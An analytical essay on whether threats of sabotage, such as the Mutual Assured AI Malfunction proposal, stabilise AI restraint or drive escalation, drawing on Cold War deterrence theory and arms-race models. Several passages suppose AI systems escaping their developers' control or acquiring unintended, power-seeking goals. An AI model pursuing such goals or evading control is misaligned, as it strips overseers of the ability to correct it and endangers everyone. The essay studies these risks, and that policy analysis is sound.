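# Deterrence and AI safety agreements: whether threats stabilise restraint or drive escalation in offensive AI

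## What deterrence is and what there is to enforce

Deterrence means trying to keep someone from doing something by making them expect to lose by it. Courts and tax offices practise it daily, but most of the theory comes from the Cold War, when American strategists had to work out how weapons too destructive to use could still influence Soviet behaviour. Since 2025, writers on artificial intelligence have returned to that theory. AI systems can now carry out or substantially assist cyberattacks, the leading companies are openly trying to build systems that exceed human ability at most mental work, and no world government can order a state to hold back. Rivals might be able to restrain each other by threatening sabotage, sanctions or retaliation against whoever goes too far, but such threats might mainly give everyone a reason to build better means of attack, especially in cyberspace, and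 so weaken the limits they were meant to enforce.

AI safety norms are shared expectations, pledges or agreements that restrict how people develop, deploy or use AI. Whether a threat can sustain such a norm depends a good deal on the kind of threat.

### Punishing, blocking and making a rival stop

The political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). The lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) describe punishment as threatening an unacceptable cost after the act, and denial as convincing an adversary that the act will not succeed at anything near an acceptable cost. A government uses punishment when it threatens to retaliate for a cyberattack, and denial when it secures its power grid so well that the attack would fail.

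Deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial have different weaknesses. Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* compares them using Snyder's 1959 monograph. Punishment threatens great damage, but the chance that anyone will carry it out is generally low, because the punisher may suffer terribly in return, and the adversary finds the damage hard to calculate. Denial threatens less damage, but does so more reliably and is easier for the adversary to calculate. Snyder thought the two could overlap somewhat. Troops on a border can resist an invasion a little, and their presence in its path also makes their government's retaliation more believable.

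That belief is what strategists call credibility. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence* (1966), pointed out that a threat can work even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener just as badly. Pedestrians stop trucks by walking in front of them. But a country's threats are believed without effort only when it is defending its own territory. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, whereas Schelling had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. Much of his chapter is about how to make other threats believable, mostly by giving up choices. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy knows that advancing means a fight. A threat to sabotage a data centre on a rival's soil looks much more like the promise to defend France, which people could doubt.

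Threats to punish minor violations can also lack credibility. Yamashita describes the "stability-instability paradox", an argument going back to Snyder that when all-out nuclear war is too terrible for either side to start, each is relatively free to provoke the other at lower levels of violence. By the same reasoning, if a state's only possible response to a modest breach of an AI agreement is catastrophic, probably nobody will believe its threat to respond.

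Schelling also coined the word "compellence" for threats meant to make an adversary do something rather than keep him from starting. The two kinds of threat differ in who has to move first. Someone who parks a car across a road deters, because the next driver to arrive decides whether to collide. Making the parked car move is harder. The approaching driver must be going too fast to stop in time, and the other driver must be able to see this and get out of the way. Compellence also needs a deadline that gives the adversary enough time to comply, but not so much that he doesn't need to. Its demands can also be less clear, since "go back" leaves open how far, unlike "stop where you are".

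Schelling added that a threat meant to make an adversary stop something it is already doing has much of this compellent character. Telling a rival to halt an AI development programme that is already running is therefore closer to compellence, whereas telling it not to launch a cyberattack is plain deterrence. A demand to halt raises the same problems of setting a deadline and deciding how much stopping is enough.

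### When complying pays

A threat deters only if its target also believes a promise that complying will prevent the harm. In Schelling's example, "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person also believes "And if you stop I won't." *The Diplomacy of Violence*, an earlier chapter of the same book, makes the general point that the pain has to appear contingent on the victim's behaviour. Assurance means both this promise and the grounds for believing it. Schelling sometimes relied on the vague prospect of his own anger to keep a child in line, but the threat failed when a second child pointed out that "Daddy's mad already", because behaving well could no longer prevent the anger.

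A little algebra shows how much assurance matters. The principle, as Schaub (2009) formulates it, is that deterrence succeeds when the threat pushes the expected value of defiance below the expected value of compliance. Suppose that a party gains *g* by violating a limit, and loses *L* if the enforcer punishes it. The enforcer punishes a violation with probability *p*. It also punishes a party that has complied, with probability *q*, perhaps because its intelligence was wrong or because it wanted to strike anyway. Violating is then worth *g* − *pL* on average, and complying is worth −*qL*. Complying is better when −*qL* > *g* − *pL*, which rearranges to

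(*p* − *q*)*L* > *g*

Suppose *g* = 10, *L* = 30 and *p* = 0.5. If the enforcer never punishes a party that complied, *q* is 0 and the left side is 0.5 × 30 = 15, which exceeds 10, so the threat deters. If *q* is 0.2, the left side drops to 0.3 × 30 = 9 and the threat fails, although the enforcer is just as strong and as willing to punish violators as before. With these numbers, the threat stops deterring once *q* reaches 1/6. If *q* equals *p*, the left side is zero and no punishment of any size will deter, which is roughly the position of Schelling's children. Deterrence depends on violators expecting worse treatment than parties that comply, so the enforcer needs both the force to punish violators and a way to assure the others that they will be spared.

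Heavier punishment can restore deterrence, but it can also encourage a build-up around the limit it enforces. If *L* doubles to 60 and *q* stays at 0.2, the left side becomes 18, and the threat deters again. But a party that complies faithfully now expects to lose 0.2 × 60 = 12, which is more than cheating was worth. That party has strong reason to spend on hardened sites, hidden backups and the means to retaliate. An anxious rival may read some of that spending as preparation for a breakout, meaning a secret or sudden advance beyond the limit.

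Denial lowers *g*, the violator's expected gain. If the prize is worth 20 and the violator has an even chance of getting it, *g* is 10. A defence that cuts the chance to 0.4 lowers *g* to 8, so the original threat, worth 9 when *q* is 0.2, is again enough to deter. The defence does not increase the expected loss of a party that complies.

The model is crude. The single number *p* bundles together detecting the violation, establishing who did it, and having the nerve to respond. An enforcer that catches every violation but answers only half of them gets the same *p* as one that catches half and answers them all. The model also supposes that both sides know the stakes and go by averages. Still, it contains something that a standard formula leaves out. Yamashita reports a condition from the political scientist Alexander George,

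*p*(*C* + *R*) > (1 − *p*)*B*

where *p* is the probability of retaliation, *C* the aggressor's cost, *R* the damage it expects to suffer and *B* its benefit from attacking. George's version has no term for punishing a party that did nothing wrong. For an invasion of Western Europe this hardly matters, since nobody is likely to confuse an army in its barracks with one that has crossed the border. It matters much more for AI development, where a permitted project and a forbidden one may look alike from outside.

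### Calm crises and growing arsenals

Even a party that wants only to be left alone may arm. The standard explanation is the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*). Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that size could also blockade or raid any country with a coast and valuable trade, whatever Britain intended.

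How bad the dilemma gets depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning how costly it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. Jervis split this into two questions that people tend to treat as one. The first is whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar the other side spends on forces that could attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other side's attack.

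The cost of defence relative to attack mostly determines arms-race stability, the condition in which neither side has reason to expand its capabilities in response to the other's. If defence is cheap, each reaction is smaller than the increase that provoked it, and spending settles down. The advantage of moving first determines crisis stability (Jervis called it short-run stability), the condition in which neither side gains by striking first in a confrontation. In 1914 the continental armies believed that whoever moved first could break up the other's mobilisation, so once war seemed likely each had strong reasons to go early. The navies prepared to defend themselves, because mines, submarines and coastal guns protected a fleet in port. The armies were wrong about the advantage of attack, but they found this out only after acting on it.

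Nuclear weapons can produce one of the two kinds of stability without the other. No defence against them works, but Jervis argued that the result resembles a world where defence dominates, because a state that can still retaliate after an attack makes attacking it pointless. Neither side gains by striking first, and on purely military grounds neither needs to match everything the other buys. But deterrence also depends on perceived resolve, and Jervis asked whether governments would start treating weapons purchases as a sign of resolve, so that failing to match the other side's build-up would look like weakness. Where governments do this, arsenals grow even though the threats prevent attacks.

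The same result can arise in a second way, which bears more directly on enforcement. After the First World War, France had promised to protect allies in Eastern Europe, and it could keep that promise only if it was able to attack Germany. Jervis observed that this ability made France a danger to Germany whatever France intended. Anyone who undertakes to punish violations of an AI norm by cyberattack is in a similar position, because the capability that makes the threat credible is also offensive, and the other side has to plan for it. A reminiscence of Schelling in War on the Rocks describes the Cold War quarrel over this as a clash of two models. In the deterrence model, an assertive policy backed by a strong military keeps the peace. In the spiral model, the same policy sets off mounting hostility and possibly war. Which model fits depends partly on the rival, since threats restrain one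 who wants to exploit others but may well provoke one who is mostly afraid.

A state can arm itself for defence without alarming others if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Jervis quoted the Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, who doubted that they ever do, saying that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." The remark applies fairly well to software flaws, because whoever finds one can repair it or exploit it.

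Time matters too. Jervis argued that states that can withstand being cheated need not react to the first ambiguous sign of menace. Advocates of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb denied that the United States had any such margin, because they thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. The AI counterpart of this margin is the response window, the time between the start of a breakout and the point at which no response can undo its advantage. If enforcers believe the window is short, they will act on thinner evidence and more often hit a party that was complying, which raises *q* in the algebra above.

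### Three acts one might deter

A deterrent threat is meant to prevent a particular act, and in AI there are at least three: developing a system beyond some limit, deploying one unsafely, and using one to attack.

Development is the hardest to judge from outside, and a threat against it has to take effect before any harm has occurred. It is the target of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 proposal that rival powers deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them. Barnett and Scher (2025) favour an internationally coordinated halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they doubt that such a standoff stays stable unless each side can see much of what the other is building. They think visibility is probably high for now, because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change.

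Unsafe deployment is often easier to see, at least when the release is public, but "unsafe" is a judgement and the harm may come from carelessness. Threats do little to prevent what nobody decides to do. Schelling remarked that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear it, cannot understand it or cannot control himself. *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth's 2026 column for Bloomberg Opinion, raises a related worry that AI models may become players themselves without the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. A threat can still make the people in charge more careful beforehand, but Schelling commented that deterrence gets no second chance when an act is final. Publishing a model for anyone to copy is final in this sense, because nobody can recall the copies.

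Using AI to attack is the closest match to what Cold War deterrence theory addressed. An intrusion or a blackout is an event with a victim, and the main difficulty is attribution, which means establishing who did it with enough confidence to respond. A norm against attacks does not limit development. Two states could observe it perfectly while building larger stocks of offensive capability every year, so success in deterring attacks is no evidence that either state is holding back on development.

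There are roughly four kinds of norms in late 2026: safety frameworks that companies write for themselves, voluntary accords, domestic laws, and talks between the United States and China. Companies can rewrite their own frameworks, signatories can leave a voluntary accord, and a domestic law does not bind a rival government. No binding limit on frontier AI between states appears to exist, though the evidence is indirect. In May 2025 Barnett and Scher treated the machinery for international restriction as not yet built, and more than a year later Kluth still describes collective pacing with mutual verification as a hope. If no such limit exists, a state that wanted to enforce one on a rival's AI development would first have to announce it unilaterally, and the rival would have only that state's word that it would be safe if it complied.

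## The argument for deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known proposal for restraining AI projects without first negotiating a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argued that the great powers can already wreck each other's most ambitious AI projects, and that each would have good reason to do so if a rival came close to superintelligence. They expect governments to hold back once they notice this. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which a superpower that launched a nuclear attack could expect the other to destroy it in return.

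### From a rival's project to a standoff

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it and kept control of it could develop new weapons faster than anyone else could respond. It might gain "subnuclear dominance", the power to subdue its enemies even though their nuclear deterrents survive. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly", in which those deterrents no longer protect its enemies, perhaps because AI has found every missile submarine. A state that lost control of its superintelligence would endanger everyone. Other governments therefore have reason to fear the project without knowing which outcome to expect.

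The urgency comes from the prospect of an "intelligence recursion", the paper's term for AI research and development that runs without human researchers. Its example is 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at about 100 times human speed. Even if they made progress only ten times faster, a decade of advances would arrive in a year, and a small lead could become impossible to close. The paper argues that a recursion at full speed would probably end in loss of control, and that officials might risk it anyway rather than lose to a rival. By its account, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest tolerable risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The paper warns that governments in an AI race might accept a risk in double-digit percentages.

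Promises of good behaviour would not help much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. Even allies would worry about a recursion, since they too would suffer if it escaped control.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to see such a project coming, because it needs enormous data centres that satellites can photograph and most AI companies are easy to spy on. They also expect rivals to be able to stop it cheaply. No defence can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push spending into the hundreds of billions. Insiders, hackers or saboteurs on the building site could still attack it. If these methods failed, a rival could threaten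 something unrelated to AI.

The threat also has to be believable. If the authors are right about the stakes, a state that threatens a data centre on foreign soil is still defending its own survival, so its threat is closer to Schelling's example of defending California than to his example of defending France. A government tempted to race for dominance would then expect to lose its project before finishing it, and would not start. This requires no agreement between states, and one frightened rival is enough. The authors hope the standoff will buy time until states can run a slow recursion together, under joint supervision and with agreed sharing of the benefits.

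### The ladder and the arsenal

The authors describe an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and physical ("kinetic") attacks on the same targets, to broader hostilities. They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Oddly, they place the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, alongside covert sabotage, although theft helps the thief catch up rather than slowing the victim down.

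The paper concedes that the standoff could slide into a wider conflict and proposes ways to reduce that risk. Each power should make clear in advance what it would do and when, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States should build large data centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos. They should also keep smugglers from supplying AI chips to rogue regimes, which might not respond sensibly to threats. The threat of sabotage gives each state leverage to demand inspections, and inspectors could tell a destabilising project from a data centre that serves consumers. One day AI systems might do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies. The paper also wants states to agree not to fortify their AI projects against sabotage, much as the superpowers agreed in the 1972 ABM Treaty to limit missile defences and so remain vulnerable to each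 other.

Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to be secure enough to keep out well-financed terrorists but deliberately vulnerable to the best efforts of the most capable states. This works only while those states have capabilities that terrorists lack. Yet they also warn that AI could give small groups hacking skills that only states and a few experts have now. If it does, a weakness left open for Beijing or Washington will be open to those groups as well.

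They openly want states to have more means of attack. They advise states to improve their ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack, so as to avoid resorting to missiles. They suggest measuring deterrence by the number of critical zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker) that could disable a major AI project. They class preparing such attacks as a "tame" problem, with clear boundaries and criteria for success, but call defining thresholds and signalling intent "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and liable to produce unintended results. Governments will probably prepare the attacks before they define thresholds and work out how to signal intent.

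The authors deny that they advocate attacking other countries' facilities, and compare themselves with analysts who described MAD without wanting nuclear war. That is fair, but a stockpile of attacks is an offensive build-up even if nobody launches them. This stockpile would also need constant renewal, because a flaw is no longer useful once somebody repairs it. A state can parade a missile, but it can't easily show a rival the flaw it means to exploit, because the rival will fix it. Each side therefore has to guess the size of the other's arsenal, and may well overestimate it.

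The case for using cyberattacks rather than missiles is that they do less damage and leave fewer visible signs, but these qualities also make them easier to order on weak evidence. A leader who would not bomb a data centre on a hunch might well approve covert sabotage of the work done there.

### A prediction and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that rivals will behave this way by default, and they also recommend that governments preserve the arrangement and make it more stable. One could accept either claim and reject the other. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls the prediction descriptive MAIM and the recommendation normative MAIM. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur, and says the prediction depends on three conditions. China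 must expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. It must then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. The United States must then back down rather than risk a world war. He puts the probabilities at roughly 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each assuming the earlier conditions are met, and multiplies them to get about a 25 per cent chance that the prediction holds.

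| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not impose a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China imposes the delay, and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China imposes the delay, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

These figures are one analyst's judgements, but they show how hard it is for every condition to hold. Even at 80 per cent for each, the chance that all of them hold is only 51 per cent. The 25 per cent also differs slightly from the chance that deterrence works, because in that row the sabotage has already happened, whereas deterrence in the strict sense would stop the American project beforehand. Delaney allows for this, noting that if Washington foresaw both the attacks and its own retreat, its best course might be not to race,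 or at least not to race visibly. A threat that discouraged only visible racing would encourage states to hide their projects.

The case for MAIM depends on what it would replace. Delaney compares a nuclear war that escalates from sabotage, a long joint slowdown, and an uninterrupted American race. People who think nuclear war would ruin the long-term future will want to avoid provoking sabotage, while those who think nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept a substantial risk of escalation to get one. The choice also depends on how much one minds sharing the future with China.

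The practical advice differs just as sharply. Supporters of MAIM should leave data centres somewhat exposed and make China more worried about an American race. People who prefer the race should fortify the data centres, promise severe retaliation against saboteurs, and reassure China that the United States will not crush it. Both groups have reason to fund research on verification, which would let states check compliance with a limit.

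### Whether a rival's AI threatens survival

The argument starts from a fear that depends heavily on the idea that AI could cancel nuclear deterrence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks this idea is wrong. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection written for RAND, an American research organisation, and the University of Pennsylvania. He uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) broadly enough to include superintelligence.

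Fearon argues that a state could escape nuclear retaliation only with a first strike that disarms its enemy or a nearly perfect defence. The strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the strike. (If a thousand independent steps each have a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that they all work is only about 37 per cent.) The defender can add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks and choose its moves at random, so that no intelligence could predict them from the information it has. Even a perfect missile shield would not rule out retaliation, because the enemy could smuggle a bomb into a city.

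Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy but is still quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. China would be far better placed than North Korea even if it lost the AI race, so Fearon sees little justification for a panicked arms race or for attacks on a rival's AI projects.

This weakens the case for MAIM but does not refute all of it. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, so he does not address the danger from a project that escapes control. He also concedes that AI might make today's nuclear forces easier to destroy, and that states would then spend heavily and perhaps dangerously to restore them. Hendrycks and Khoja, writing the same month, put less weight on any single weapon than on how fast a state with superintelligence could invent and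 field new ones. That speed is a reason to doubt that the defender would always have time to adapt, but it does not show that the attacker could ever be confident enough to strike.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr doubts that superintelligence will arrive suddenly. He expects it to come unevenly and in many small steps, with slower progress in biology, for example, than in some other fields. Discoveries will still have to be validated and factories built. If he is right, no single moment would justify an attack. But he is probably wrong about the most important moment if AI systems that improve AI can compress ten years of progress into one.

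Karl Mueller of RAND, in another of the essays by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends more on what decision-makers believe about AI than on what it can do. A government convinced that its rival is about to become invulnerable has a motive for preventive attack, even if it is wrong. Other beliefs could make an attack less likely. Chinese leaders, for example, might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if they expected to copy it and put it to better use. They would then rather spy on American laboratories than damage them.

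Mueller's point creates a difficulty for anyone promoting MAIM. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the deterrent can hold back the leading states only if they already believe in the danger. Persuading them of the danger would make the threat of sabotage more credible but also give them a stronger reason to strike early.

### Whether rivals can see it coming

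The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold accepts much of the reasoning but doubts that states can watch each other well enough. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) describes two errors. A state may mistake a harmless project for a bid for dominance. For example, Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and activate its sabotage plans. A state may also miss a real bid and lose everything.

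Arnold gives several reasons to expect both. Chips and data centres are visible, but new algorithms are harder to see and may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model built relatively cheaply. A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can report it. Many laboratories, some with several sites, are harder to watch than one. Spying can also provoke a crisis, particularly since spies who measure a rival's progress can also steal its technology. Each side might then decide to attack first because it expects the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough.

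False alarms would be common even with quite good intelligence. Suppose that 5 of every 100 large projects are bids for dominance, and that analysts flag 90 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the rest. They will flag 4.5 dangerous projects and 9.5 harmless ones, so about two alarms in three will be false. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever analysts are looking for something rare.

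Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but reply that it comes from the race itself. They argue that states would fear each other's projects even if nobody had thought of MAIM, and that the proposal at least adds inspections and talks. Some critics say a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months or years, which leaves time to respond.

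The reply partly meets the objection, because the fear would exist anyway. But a government that has prepared cyberattacks and announced that it may use them can act on a false alarm more quickly than one that has done neither. Inspections would reduce these errors, but only after rivals accept them, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to accept them largely because of pressure from the threat of sabotage. So states would at first have to rely on espionage alone to decide whether to carry out the threat, when mistakes are most likely.

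MAIM's proponents have a better answer to the complaint that it lacks a clear threshold. They set the threshold at the point where a huge fleet of AIs autonomously builds its successors, and they argue that deterrence doesn't require precision. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has seemed willing to test the limit. Delaney still sees room for salami tactics, in which a state enlarges its training runs a little at a time so that no one step seems worth a crisis. An ambiguous threshold may therefore be less effective against a gradual advance than against a sudden leap.

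### Whether the target would give way

In March 2025 Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published an early critique at RAND. Mazarr restates its main points, which are that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could then prevent the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja quote another point from the critique, that a state loses about as much by halting a programme as by having a rival destroy it, since the programme is gone either way.

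Some algebra makes this last point clearer. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *c* the cost of trying, and *s* the chance that sabotage stops the attempt. Racing is worth (1 − *s*)*V* − *c*. If holding back is worth *W*, the threat deters when (1 − *s*)*V* − *c* < *W*, which is to say when

*s* > 1 − (*c* + *W*)/*V*

If *V* = 100, *c* = 5 and holding back is worth nothing (*W* = 0), sabotage must succeed more than 95 per cent of the time to deter a state from racing. If a state that holds back can expect a share of safer AI later (*W* = 20), the threshold falls to 75 per cent. The RAND paper is therefore right that losing the project may not deter a determined racer unless sabotage is almost certain to work or restraint offers something better.

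Sabotage that makes the attempt fail is mostly deterrence by denial. Unlike a better defence, it requires weapons that can also hit, by mistake, a project that stayed within the limit, and each such mistake lowers *W*.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined racer. The racer would have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. If rivals tied their worst threats to recursion, it might switch to slower methods. Measured interventions would show that rivals were serious. If the racer fortified anyway and refused to negotiate, that would confirm its hostile intentions to rivals, who could then consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps."

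This is a much weaker claim than preventing a bid for dominance, though slowing the bid and making it less reckless may still be worthwhile. But fortification is poor evidence of hostility, since a state that merely fears a mistaken attack would fortify too. The regime's supporters would make the security dilemma worse by treating fortification as grounds for escalation.

They also say that MAIM does not depend on attribution. A developer who expects sabotage to ruin the project has reason to stop, whoever the saboteur is. That is correct for denial, but not for assurance, the promise that a developer who complies will not be attacked. When a training run fails at a company that has respected every limit, the company may not know whether the cause was a fault or an attack, and a rival that kept its promise cannot easily prove it.

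Delaney considers whether the United States would back down if China threatened it. American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and a negotiated settlement would leave both countries intact. But politicians might see giving in as weakness, and China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. He expects the US government to be more willing to slow down if China does too. Private companies also make most of the important American decisions about AI, so China would have to frighten the government into restraining them.

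Hendrycks and Khoja do not really settle whether threats of sabotage lead to restraint or escalation. They say they do not believe a state would bid for dominance at all costs if it expected a robust response. But two governments can each be sure, at the same time, that the other will retreat.

### Preventive war, or self-defence

The RAND critics called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", and Mazarr later described MAIM as relying on threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that their critics mistake self-defence for aggression. In their view, the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one, and other states might reasonably treat its attempt as an act of war.

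Mueller notes that pre-emptive war, which anticipates an imminent attack, may be legal, while preventive war usually is not. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But a rival training an AI system has not begun an attack. Unless one accepts that a bid for superintelligence is an imminent attack, sabotaging it is preventive, and calling it pre-emption would not make the victim less likely to retaliate.

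Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, also allows for security threats by a coalition in extreme cases. He distinguishes them from a pre-emptive strike because the coalition would be enforcing defined safety standards that somebody had violated. A developer can read such standards and comply with them, whereas under the simplest form of MAIM it has to guess what will alarm a foreign intelligence agency.

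Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the deterrent would not last. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do without giant data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets. Security will also improve, perhaps because AI systems will find and fix flaws. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stop working while states still fear their rivals' AI projects, missile strikes will be the only option left, and a mistaken belief about what is inside one data centre could lead to nuclear escalation.

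They stop short of rejecting deterrence, because a race would also increase the risk of nuclear escalation and they say they cannot determine which risk is greater. They also cannot say whether deterrence makes AI systems more or less likely to end up with goals their makers did not intend. A standoff gives researchers more time to prevent this, but it also rewards governments for building systems that seek power over an adversary. They would examine deterrence most seriously if catastrophe looked imminent, and otherwise put more hope in international agreements with verification and enforcement.

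There is little disagreement about how long MAIM should last. Hendrycks and Khoja also want it to last only for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime they can verify. The dispute is over whether mutual sabotage makes that move more or less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja think wary states would accept inspectors only because of the threats. But a state that expects sabotage also has reason to hide the location and weak points of its best projects, which an inspector would learn.

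### Protecting the projects instead

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, reverses the advice on fortification. Mazarr argues that MAD kept the peace because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, and that a constant threat of pre-emption creates the opposite condition. He would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would watch Chinese AI closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and disperse, conceal and harden its own AI facilities so that they are difficult to destroy. Most of all, it would prepare society for cyberattacks, engineered diseases and AI systems that escape control.

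This would remove much of the incentive to strike first, and it requires no arsenal aimed at laboratories. But it has drawbacks. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not achieve much between governments that trust each other so little. He wants the fullest possible knowledge of Chinese AI while recommending concealment at home, and if China followed the same advice, each side would know less about the other's AI. Mueller, who discusses protection as one of several ways to avert attacks, adds that the defender pays most of the cost in advance and gains little if an attacker can choose a remaining weak point.

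RAND published a related plan in April 2026, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter the military capabilities that adversaries build with AI. They aim to make sure the country can survive whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or restrict its pace.

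Both RAND proposals would deter attacks without capping AI development. That makes them safer than MAIM if the main danger is a war over AI. They offer less protection if an American or Chinese developer loses control of its system, because a government that has promised not to interfere and faces a well-protected project has few ways to stop it. MAIM leaves every project vulnerable to sabotage, so governments keep that option.

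### What the analogies can establish

Most of the argument on every side relies on analogy. Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel with MAD a teaching device and say that their case rests on features peculiar to AI. That is a fair answer to critics who object only that MAIM lacks a secure second strike. But it also means that they cannot cite MAD's record in support of MAIM. Decades without nuclear war are evidence about threats to retaliate after an attack, and only weak evidence about threats to sabotage a project before one.

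Other comparisons raise similar problems. The American power grid has not suffered a crippling cyberattack, but that could be because vague threats deter or because no rival has yet had enough reason to attack it. American action against Iran shows that a frightened state may attack a foreign programme, but not that the prospect of attack makes programmes stop, since successful deterrence would have made the action unnecessary. The ABM Treaty is a precedent for staying vulnerable by agreement, but the superpowers had to negotiate it. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that MAIM can steady the situation without lengthy treaty negotiations.

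An analogy can show that an arrangement is possible and suggest what to check before relying on it, such as whether each side can see the forbidden act and whether restraint brings safety. But the conclusion depends on how often sabotage would succeed and how many alarms would be false, which an analogy can't establish. It also can't show how a rival would respond to a growing arsenal of cyberattacks. A rival that can protect its projects cheaply will probably fortify them, while one that would find protection ruinously expensive may hold back or build an arsenal of its own.

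## When arms-race models predict a build-up

People have used mathematics for about a century to work out how a state will respond to a rival's growing arsenal. In the best-known early model, by the English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, states simply react to each other. In recent models of AI races, states weigh their options and choose. Some of these models predict a race and others don't, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what happens to a state that holds back.

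### Richardson's equations

Let *x* and *y* be the amounts of arms that two states hold. Richardson supposed that they change at the rates

*dx*/*dt* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

*dy*/*dt* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The term *ky* is the first state's reaction to its rival's arms, so a larger *k* means a more nervous state. The term *ax* is how much expense and fatigue slow the first state's build-up, an effect that grows with its arsenal. The constant *g* stands for grievances and ambitions that would lead the state to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. The letters *l*, *b* and *h* are the corresponding values for the second state.

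The arsenals stop changing when both rates are zero, which happens when *x* = (*ky* + *g*)/*a* and *y* = (*lx* + *h*)/*b*. Suppose the first state then acquires one extra unit. The second state eventually adds *l*/*b* units in response, and the first answers each of those with *k*/*a* more. A full round of reactions has turned one extra unit into *kl*/*ab* units. If that is less than one, each round is smaller than the one before and the race settles down, so the condition for stability is

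*ab* > *kl*

The standard mathematical test gives the same answer. A disturbance grows or shrinks at rates *λ* that solve *λ*² + (*a* + *b*)*λ* + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0. If *a*, *b*, *k* and *l* are positive, both rates are negative, and the disturbance dies out, exactly when *ab* > *kl*.

Suppose the two states are identical, with *a* = 0.3, *k* = 0.2 and *g* = 1, and start with equal arsenals. Each arsenal then grows at the rate 1 − 0.1*x*, which reaches zero at *x* = 10. Doubling the grievance to *g* = 2 raises the level at which they settle to 20. But if *g* stays at 1 and *k* rises to 0.4, the growth rate becomes 1 + 0.1*x*, which is always positive and increases as the arsenals grow, so they never settle.

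A threat can therefore encourage a build-up in two ways. It can add to a rival's general sense of danger, which raises *g* and leads to a higher but stable level of arms. Or it can make each side react more strongly to the other's arms, which raises *k* and may start a runaway race. Grievance does not appear in the stability condition, so in this model even states that hate each other can have a stable balance.

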